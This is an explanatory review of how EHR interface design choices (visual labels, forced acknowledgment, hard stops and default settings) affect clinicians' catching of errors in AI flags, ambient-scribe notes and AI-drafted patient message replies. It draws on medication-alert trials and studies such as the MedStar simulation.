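# How interface design affects clinicians' review of AI output in electronic health records: labels, forced acknowledgment and default settings

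## How AI output enters the record and what review has to catch

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians read and write a patient's notes, orders, results and messages. Hospitals have been adding two kinds of AI to it. Predictive models estimate risks, such as the risk that a patient is developing sepsis, and a warning or recommendation they put on the screen is an AI flag. Language models write text, such as visit notes, hospital summaries and replies to patients' messages. This text is an AI draft until a clinician has checked it and signed or sent it. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to the record, according to ONC, the US government's office for health IT. Generative AI was newer, and a survey of 2,174 hospitals that year, which TechTarget's *Survey* summarises, counted 31.5% as early adopters. Both percentages are probably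 higher now.

Both flags and drafts depend on a person reviewing the output before it has any effect. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter", but adds that people do not always review as effectively and consistently as this arrangement assumes. How well this review works depends on training, time and the model. It may also depend on how the software marks AI output, whether the clinician has to confirm something before going on, and what happens if the clinician does nothing.

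### From the consultation to the signature

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe working in an Amsterdam cardiology clinic with the scribe that Epic, a large EHR vendor, builds into its product. The cardiologist opens the patient's chart on the desktop, asks for consent and taps a phone, which serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the recording, and 15 to 60 seconds later the progress note in the chart is filled in. The system may also propose orders. The cardiologist reads the note, makes any necessary changes and signs it.

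Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Each stage works from what the previous one passed on. A swelling that the doctor saw but never mentioned may not reach the draft, and a doctor's question about chest pain can be recorded as the patient's complaint. In Amsterdam, the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. After a patient described their cancer history, it also drafted a cardiology note with advice to continue chemotherapy. Anyone would notice the first mistake, but the second is harder to catch because it reads like something a doctor might have written.

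A clinician can rewrite or delete any part of an AI-drafted note before signing it. Signing makes the note final and the clinician responsible for it. CMS, the agency that runs the US insurance programme for older people, defines a handwritten signature in *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". According to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a July 2025 update clarified that records transcribed by AI also need a clinician's signature. The hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) likewise require the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry about it. A signature is therefore evidence that somebody accepted the text, but not that they read it. Colleagues will then treat the note as the doctor's own account, and an error in it can affect later treatment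 decisions and bills.

Sending a message has much the same effect, but mistakes are harder to correct because the patient may act on the message straight away. Flags contain no text to fix. A clinician can act on a flag, dismiss it or ignore it, but can't edit the score behind it.

### Three design choices

A visual label is any mark on the screen, such as a tag, colour or icon, that gives information about AI output. One example is a grey tag above a note with the words "Drafted by AI, not yet reviewed". More specific labels include confidence signals, which indicate how likely a particular output is to be right, and source links, which lead from an AI statement to the passage in the record or transcript it is based on.

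Forced acknowledgment requires the clinician to complete a step before continuing work. For example, a sepsis warning might cover the chart until the doctor clicks "I have seen this". The doctor is then free to act as they choose. A hard stop goes further and blocks an action, either outright or until the clinician meets a stated condition.

The default setting is what the system does or shows if the clinician makes no choice. When a nurse opens a patient's message, the reply box may already contain an AI draft, or it may be empty, with a button that fetches one. The nurse has the same options either way, but in the first design the AI's wording goes out unless someone changes it. The Amsterdam scribe uses the first kind of default, with its note already in place.

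### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A much-cited study measured it in radiology, using simple category suggestions instead of written drafts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Every image came with a category that the readers believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, which gave the readers grounds to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that readers categorized correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society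 that published the study.

| Readers | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 images with a wrong suggestion, an average inexperienced reader got two or three right, and a very experienced reader got five or six right.

These numbers don't transfer to a working clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions give. The experiment does establish fairly well that long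 experience reduces the effect without removing it.

The study did not test a design feature, since every reader had the same screen. In the press release, Thomas Dratsch suggested remedies for later work, including showing the system's confidence in each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Another experiment that Sánchez describes bears more directly on labels. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. If that carries over to the EHR, a tag that only identifies text as AI-written may not do much to help clinicians catch errors.

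Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings unread after seeing too many that did not matter. The Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false positives and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Doctors who received these alerts would very likely learn to dismiss them unread, since doing so would usually have been correct.

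Reducing one of these problems can worsen the other. An extra warning or click may interrupt automation bias on one screen, but people who have to click through it fifty times a day learn to do so without looking.

### Catch rate and edit rate

The catch rate is the share of errors in AI output that the reviewer corrects before the output is final. Measuring it takes work because someone has to plant the errors or find them by checking the drafts against what happened. The edit rate is the share of drafts, or of words in them, that the reviewer changes, whether or not they were wrong. It is much easier to report because software can calculate it by comparing the draft with the signed version.

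The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully a clinician reviewed a draft. A doctor who reads every line of a good draft and finds nothing to change leaves the same edit log as one who signs without reading. Another may shorten the history and fix the headings but miss a wrong dose. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians edit to correct errors and restore missing details, but also to match the conventions of their specialty and to satisfy billing and legal scrutiny. In the classification used in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), correcting a factual error is one of five types of clinical edit. Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" belongs to another type, as does making a statement sound more or less certain. A text-similarity score hides these differences. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*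 points out that such a score gives one figure for the whole note without showing what content changed.

Heavy editing may not lead to measurable improvement. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) used simulated consultations in which either an AI system or a human clinician questioned the patient and prepared a note for a supervising physician. The supervisors saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, but an independent panel that compared edited with unedited notes found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care. Many of the edits shortened long notes.

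*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had written notes with the help of that draft. Five removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. Unlike an edit rate, this count measures whether physicians caught an error, but one error and six physicians are too few to support a general estimate.

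### Why omissions are harder to see

A reviewer can catch a false statement by questioning a sentence on the screen, but catching an omission requires comparing the draft with an independent account of the visit, from memory or the chart. Kuhn and *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) both make this argument. AHRQ notes that people remember what they compose better than what they only read, so clinicians who rely on a scribe to write their notes may remember less of the visit when they review the draft. Labels and source links attach to text in the draft, so they cannot mark what it omits.

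Estimates of how many scribe errors are omissions vary widely. Kuhn cites a simulation with five scribe products in which omissions made up 76.3% of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three scribes already in use and found 23.1%, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. They argue that differences in method alone could explain gaps of that size. Invented statements can be more harmful than omissions. In figures that O´Kane and colleagues collect, 44% of invented sentences could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of omissions. False statements can also be hard to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a summary that described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", a one-word change that could alter treatment.

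*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught omissions and objective errors about equally often, a quarter to a third of each. This is the only direct comparison to hand, and it does not support the claim that people miss omissions more often than other errors, which is based mostly on reasoning. Perhaps omissions are harder to catch in principle, but busy reviewers do badly at both. Some evidence does suggest that people look less carefully where the AI has marked nothing. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers worked with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The test set was small and deliberately full of errors.

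### What a better catch rate would buy

In a hypothetical clinic, software produces 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain one serious error each. If clinicians catch a third of the errors, they correct about 17 drafts and sign or send about 33 with the error still in them. If they catch two-thirds, they sign or send about 17 with errors, so doubling the catch rate keeps about 17 more serious errors out of the record.

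Now suppose the new screen achieves this by making every review 30 seconds longer. Over 1,000 drafts, that adds 8 hours and 20 minutes, or half an hour for each additional error caught. Reviewers spend most of that extra time on the 950 drafts with no serious errors, because they can't know in advance which ones those are.

Half an hour of review is worthwhile if it stops a dangerous prescription, but it is harder to justify when compared with the time the software saves. Kuhn cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which using AI scribes was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patients. At 20 visits per eight hours, an extra 30 seconds of review per visit would use up ten of those 16 minutes.

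Each additional error caught also takes more time as the drafts get better. With 5 serious errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 50, the same improvement in review catches fewer than two more errors, at about five hours each. Reviewers who almost never find anything also have less reason to look, and AHRQ describes this decline in vigilance around highly reliable systems. The 5% error rate used here (50 per 1,000) is only a round number. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard they applied.

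### Who decides what the screen looks like

The EHR vendor, the AI vendor and the hospital all affect how AI output enters the record. Sometimes the two vendors are the same company, as with Epic's scribe, and some hospitals build their own predictive models. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) divides the performance of an AI scribe into three levels. The technical level is the accuracy of the speech recognition and language model before a clinician sees the draft. The interface level covers how clinicians read, edit and finalise the draft. The system level covers the conditions around the scribe's use, such as staffing, the pace of visits and who does the reviewing. An inaccurate note could result from limited training data, a screen that makes review awkward or bad audio in the room, so a hospital can't tell from the error alone what to fix.

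The AI vendor designs the layout, colours and icons, and how clinicians edit or accept text. It must work within requirements set by EHR vendors such as Epic, Oracle Health, Meditech and athenahealth, which each limit what outside software can display in their records and how clinicians can interact with it. The hospital chooses the product, trains the staff and arranges the work around it. The same AI scribe may therefore behave differently in two hospitals, so results from one may not hold in the other.

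Vendors can demonstrate their screens and explain their design, but according to Biro and colleagues, few supply systematic evidence of how clinicians navigate the interface, detect errors or cope with the mental load. They add that frequent updates would quickly make such evidence outdated. "Few" is an informed impression rather than a count, since the paper grew out of discussion among experts, and its listed affiliations include the scribe company Suki. The paper advises hospitals to run their own usability tests, for example by watching clinicians work through simulated cases. To measure its own catch rate, a hospital would have to put known errors into those cases and count how many the clinicians catch.

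## Medication alerts and order defaults before generative AI

Hospitals were testing medication warnings and order defaults long before language models began drafting notes. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software checks for known interactions with the patient's other drugs and shows a warning if it finds one. It also fills in parts of the order, such as the number of tablets. Trials of these two features are the best available evidence on how forced acknowledgment and default settings affect clinicians' behaviour, although none involved text written by AI.

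### Requiring a response and blocking the order

A passive alert shows information and requires no response. A soft stop, a kind of forced acknowledgment, lets the order through once the clinician responds, usually by giving a reason. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested a compulsory response and a near-complete block in two randomised trials that started a week apart in August 2006. Both trials concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when combined with certain other drugs.

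Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a compulsory response on 1,963 clinicians. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin together with an ibuprofen-type painkiller. One group had to respond to it, while the other saw the commercial software's passive alert. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the compulsory response (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), a result consistent with anything from a moderate benefit to a doubling of the odds.

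The other trial tested what Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a "nearly hard stop" for prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination. Clinicians who triggered the new alert saw a message that the system could not process the order. They could get past it only by entering the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic or by phoning the pharmacist.

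The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of 148 in the control group. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, since a pharmacist's call could still change the prescription later.

Four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Strom thought the prescribers had probably been distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacy. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months, although Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm. The board had at first resisted the trial because it thought the alert so obviously useful that withholding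 it from the control group would be unethical.

The trial's main measure counted the desired response both when a clinician reconsidered the combination and when a clinician meant to call the pharmacy but forgot. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued that going without the antibiotic was a greater risk to these patients than the interaction.

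### How often clinicians override ordinary alerts

Most medication alerts are much easier to override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the available studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

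Many of these overrides are appropriate. In a hospital study reported by Becker's Hospital Review, clinicians overrode 73.3% of medication alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. The share varies widely by type of alert. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy warnings were appropriate, while most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not. An override rate, like an edit rate for AI drafts, therefore doesn't show whether clinicians' decisions were appropriate.

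It is also weak evidence of alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue. They argue that fatigue is the more likely explanation when clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. If clinicians override one type far more than the rest, they may be misjudging that hazard, or the alert may be poorly designed.

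An alert can be useful even if most clinicians dismiss it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported some benefit to prescribing. If one warning in five changes a dangerous order, that may justify the other four, depending on how much time and attention they take.

### What happened when a hospital lost its hard stops

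In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital unintentionally ran the reverse of Strom's experiment when it replaced its home-built record system with Epic. The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations and required clinicians to give a reason for overriding warnings about moderately dangerous ones. The version of Epic it installed let clinicians override any interaction alert without giving a reason and dismiss a whole batch with one click. Only colour, icon and label distinguished severe warnings from mild ones.

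Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before and after the switch to the new system. Acceptance of the most severe alerts, meaning that the clinician cancelled one of the two drugs, fell from 100% to 8.4%. The earlier rate was 100% because the old system gave clinicians no other option. The new system also warned about many more combinations, some of them unimportant, so the fairest comparison uses drug pairs that triggered an alert in both systems.

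| Drug pair | Rule in the old system | Accepted, old system | Accepted, Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | Blocked | 56 of 56 (100%) | 8 of 37 (21.6%) |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | Blocked | 44 of 44 (100%) | 11 of 61 (18.0%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | Reason required | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | Reason required | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |

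The first two rows suggest that it was mainly the old block that had kept doctors from prescribing ciprofloxacin with tizanidine. When the software allowed the combination, they went ahead in about four out of five cases, despite a warning marked as severe.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because other things changed when the required reason was dropped. Dropping it may have lowered acceptance, but the timing of the alerts also changed. The old system showed a warning as soon as the doctor chose a drug, while Epic showed it only at signing, when the doctor had already done most of the work. Interruptive interaction alerts also rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. The hospital later switched off the mildest alerts, which roughly halved interruptions, but acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue cannot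 fully explain the fall in acceptance, and that timing and how people interact with the alerts probably matter more.

### Newer results on forced responses

A Shanghai hospital reported a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's review software had flagged in 2024. When the software only notified the doctor, 0.99% of the flagged prescriptions were stopped, compared with 54.2% when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 96.91% when revision was compulsory.

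The middle figure is much more favorable to forced acknowledgment than Strom's 25%, but nobody assigned the warnings at random, and the three levels covered different problems. Doctors withdrew or changed 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged for an unsuitable indication (the condition the drug was supposed to treat). A wrong dose is often easy to correct, whereas acting on a warning about the indication means reconsidering the reason for prescribing the drug at all.

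Targeting alerts narrowly may also help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers painkiller alerts that appear only for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because they took past use as evidence that the drug was safe.

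In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that most of the studies that measured care delivery found an improvement, and that hard stops did better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons. None of the studies compared how often hard and soft stops led to adverse events, which is the comparison most needed after the Philadelphia trial.

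The review also found clinicians working around the blocks. One hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Recording did not increase, and some doctors said they avoided the template because of the hard stop. Elsewhere, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment even when it left contradictory entries in the chart. At six Veterans Affairs medical centres, clinicians had to answer a question about why they overrode critical interaction alerts, but 53% of the responses were "no reason provided".

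### Changing what happens if the clinician does nothing

Defaults can change orders without interrupting clinicians. Patel and colleagues (2015) changed a drug search so that physicians who entered a brand name saw only generic equivalents in the results. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* summarises the study, which compared 204 physicians who had the new screen with 51 who did not. Generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points more in the group with the new screen for beta blockers and by 4 points more for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors, a type of stomach drug, the difference was 2.1 points and could easily have been due to chance.

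*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a stronger test, a cluster randomised trial that assigned whole sites instead of individual doctors. It covered 32 primary care sites, four emergency departments and 21,331 opioid prescriptions. Lowering the default to 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. Patients' use of health services did not differ significantly between groups.

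Some studies without randomisation found much larger effects. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7% after 90 days became the default. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed nine default changes, and outcomes improved after all nine. One hospital made a platelet count the default after a blood transfusion, then reversed the change to check whether the default was responsible. Doctors ordered the test for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% while the default was in place and 7.5% after it was removed.

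The strength of doctors' existing views probably explains much of the gap between 7.6 points and more than 50. Most have a view on how many opioid tablets an injured patient needs, but fewer will have one on whether to order a routine blood count.

Defaults can also keep working for years, though it is hard to say how much of a long-term change they cause. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* found that the average opioid prescription after surgery was 35% smaller five years after a health system in Connecticut lowered its default. The number of opioid prescriptions in the state fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021, so prescriptions might have become somewhat smaller even without the new default. Redesigning the order screen does not always work, either. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value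 care* found favourable results in only 5 of 13 studies that used order sets and preference lists to discourage unnecessary care.

### Why blocks and defaults change behaviour

A hard stop blocks the prescription until a condition is met, whether or not the doctor reads the warning carefully. This explains both the large effect in Philadelphia and the delays, because the block also held up prescriptions that patients needed. A compulsory click lets the order through as soon as the doctor clicks, so it can help only if the doctor also stops to think. The painkiller trial found no sign that this happened often enough to matter.

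A default works because most people leave it alone. Changing it takes effort, and a busy doctor may not notice it or may assume that somebody chose it for a good reason. In the platelet study, almost no doctors went on ordering the test after the hospital reversed the change, which suggests that the default had changed their orders without persuading them that the test was worthwhile.

### From a known hazard to an unknown error

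These results apply only partly to AI output. The Philadelphia team could block a dangerous order because they knew in advance which drug combination to look for, warfarin plus one particular antibiotic. A hospital can't write that kind of rule for an AI-drafted note, where the error might be a wrong dose in the third paragraph or a symptom the patient never had. Software that could reliably identify the wrong sentence could also correct it or at least highlight it.

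A hospital can require clinicians to tick a box saying they reviewed the draft before they sign it. This requirement enforces only the tick, so although it looks like a hard stop, the closer precedent is the painkiller alert that made no measurable difference. Even that alert had an advantage, because it named the two drugs and left the doctor with one decision, while the box leaves the clinician to search the whole draft.

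A confirmation box on every AI draft would also appear far more often than interaction alerts do. Even after the change that Wright and colleagues studied, Brigham's doctors saw about 11 of these alerts per 100 orders. Most of the AI drafts may contain nothing seriously wrong.

The default studies apply better to AI drafts, but they suggest a risk. The hospital had chosen 10 tablets as a better starting point than a larger number, so it was desirable for doctors to leave the number unchanged. An AI draft that is already in the note is also a default, but its content is new each time and nobody has checked it. The same tendency to leave defaults unchanged would therefore preserve the draft's errors along with its correct sentences. The size of this effect is uncertain, because doctors may be more alert when reading a paragraph about their own patient than when accepting a tablet count.

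The older evidence applies most directly where AI output resembles an order. If an ambient scribe proposes a prescription, the hospital can choose whether to pre-select it, and ordinary interaction checks can still block a dangerous combination. A rule might also catch a few specific errors in text, such as a drug that appears in the draft but not in the patient's medication list. An alert for that mismatch would show the clinician where to look, but it would also fire whenever the doctor had just started a drug that was not yet on the list.

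## AI-drafted replies to patient messages

Patients can write to their care team through an online portal connected to the EHR. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. Clinicians answer many of them outside working hours. To reduce this work, Epic added a feature that drafts replies.

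### How Epic's inbox presents a draft

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of the drafting tool that Stanford's clinics tried in the summer of 2023. When a patient's message arrived, one language model categorized it as general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. The category determined the instructions for a second model, GPT-4, which wrote the draft. GPT-4 also received the last clinic note and a few details from the chart, such as the patient's age and allergies. The system skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

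The clinician then saw the patient's message and the AI's draft, and could choose "Start with Draft", which put the draft in the reply box for editing, or "Start Blank Reply", which opened an empty box. Either way, the patient received nothing until the clinician sent the reply.

On this screen, the AI's wording enters the reply only if the clinician chooses to start with the draft. The order defaults in the previous section suggest that more of that wording would reach patients if the reply box were pre-filled. The AI can also influence a blank reply, because Epic shows the draft before the clinician chooses. Someone who reads it and then starts blank may still repeat its advice or its omissions.

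No trial appears to have compared the two screens. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports an experiment at an Indian eye hospital with nine ophthalmologists and 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors answered in a blank box, in a box that already held a draft by GPT-4o, or with a draft they could change only by typing instructions to the model. Each question got one answer by each method, and other doctors in the study rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

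| Method | Drafts edited | Mean time per answer | Mean length | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank box | n/a | 52.0 seconds | 90 characters | 14 of 144 |
| Draft already in the box | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 27.9 seconds | 335 characters | 7 of 144 |
| Draft changed by instruction | 51 of 144 (35.4%) | 46.4 seconds | 352 characters | 5 of 144 |

The doctors left more than three-quarters of the pre-filled drafts unedited. Even so, the raters found the answers that began as drafts more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those the doctors wrote themselves. Almost all the time saved came from the unedited drafts. When a doctor edited a draft, the answer took 50.2 seconds on average, about as long as writing one from scratch.

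One doctor described leaving in advice that patients could wash their hair a week after surgery, because the draft was "not completely wrong", although the doctor would have advised waiting two weeks. Pre-filled drafts probably have most of their effect this way, because a doctor reading one may change only what seems clearly wrong rather than give the advice they think best, as they would when writing from scratch. The doctors did correct some clear errors, such as a draft's statement that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery.

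Nobody planted errors in these drafts, so the experiment doesn't measure how often doctors catch errors. The doctors also could not decline a draft and start with a blank reply, an option that Epic's screen offers.

### The MedStar simulation

In a 2025 simulation run by MedStar Health with Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington to each review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had planted serious errors in four of the drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed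 to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), four drafts contained errors, and for each one, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited something else and left the error in. Anyone using edit logs to measure review would have counted those physicians as active reviewers.

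PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 95% of the same physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. But they show that a hospital can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether its clinicians are catching mistakes. Biro and colleagues suggest that the run of good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. They also mention automation bias and overwork, but the simulation did not separate these explanations.

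The simulation is good evidence that errors in AI drafts get through physicians' review, but it had no group answering the same messages without AI. Some physicians might have missed the child's ketoacidosis on their own, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much harm the drafts added. All the physicians also worked under the same conditions, so the simulation can't show whether a label, a compulsory click or a different default would have helped.

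The MedStar experiment was also small, with four errors and 20 participants. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, which is probably more often than in practice. For comparison, Hu and colleagues' review describes a separate simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The MedStar experiment also appears to be the one cited earlier for comparing omissions with objective errors, so the two results should not count as separate evidence.

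### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In the Stanford pilot, 162 clinicians had access to drafts for five weeks. Garcia and colleagues report that the average clinician clicked "Start with Draft" for 20% of the replies where a draft was available. Heavy users of the inbox used drafts less often. Based on the paper's counts, clinicians chose only about one in seven of all available drafts. Pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, and nurses in the same clinics used 11%.

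AI drafts saved clinicians no time in a pilot at Stanford, but those who answered surveys before and after it reported less mental load and less exhaustion. Fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, and the pilot had no control group. Having a draft to start from may make replying feel easier even when it takes just as long.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) tested the same feature at UC San Diego with a stronger study design. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 other physicians who had none. With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Their replies were 17.9% longer, but the time they spent writing did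 not change significantly.

In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. The increase could be a good sign, since physicians have to read a draft to check it. But one draft printed in the paper is 103 words long, and most people would need more than 20 seconds to read it properly. Many physicians probably skimmed the draft and decided quickly whether to use it. Those who clicked "Start with Draft" could still read it closely in the reply box, where the study counted the time as writing.

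A later study at NYU Langone Health covered more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Use of drafts rose from 12% to about 20%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. NYU Tandon's own account, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so the 24-second difference may be due to easier messages rather than the drafts.

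Time spent on drafts that clinicians don't use can cancel out the time saved by those they do. Suppose clinicians see 1,000 drafts and use 194 of them, the share at NYU. If each draft they use saves 24 seconds, they save 78 minutes. But if they spend six seconds glancing at each of the other 806, they lose about 81 minutes. The researchers estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, which suggests that six seconds is too low for anyone who reads the whole draft.

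Clinicians' use of AI drafts varied at other sites. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used 12% of drafts. In another, use was 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and likewise found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them.

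Clinicians at work edited more heavily than the MedStar physicians, who often changed nothing, but the clinicians were editing drafts they had chosen to use, and many of their changes were personal touches or extra details. Their heavier editing doesn't establish that they catch more errors, because none of the live studies described here measured how many errors reached patients.

### Low use as a safeguard

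The option to start with a blank reply may protect patients even when clinicians don't review drafts carefully. A clinician who rejects a draft because it is too long, or because typing two lines is quicker, also discards any errors in it without noticing them.

If clinicians at the hypothetical clinic from the first section keep all 1,000 drafts and miss two-thirds of the 50 serious errors, the share missed in the MedStar simulation, patients receive about 33 faulty replies. If they start with only a fifth of the drafts, and the faulty ones are as likely to be chosen as the rest, they start with 10 faulty drafts and, at the same catch rate, send about 7 faulty replies to patients.

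This calculation favors the two buttons too much, because it assumes that clinicians who start with a blank reply are unaffected by the draft they have just seen, and that nobody deletes a pre-filled draft. Still, the difference between 33 and 7 is large enough that a hospital should think hard before switching from a choice to a pre-filled box. The hospital would probably get more use out of the drafts, but it would also rely on clinicians' review for many more of them.

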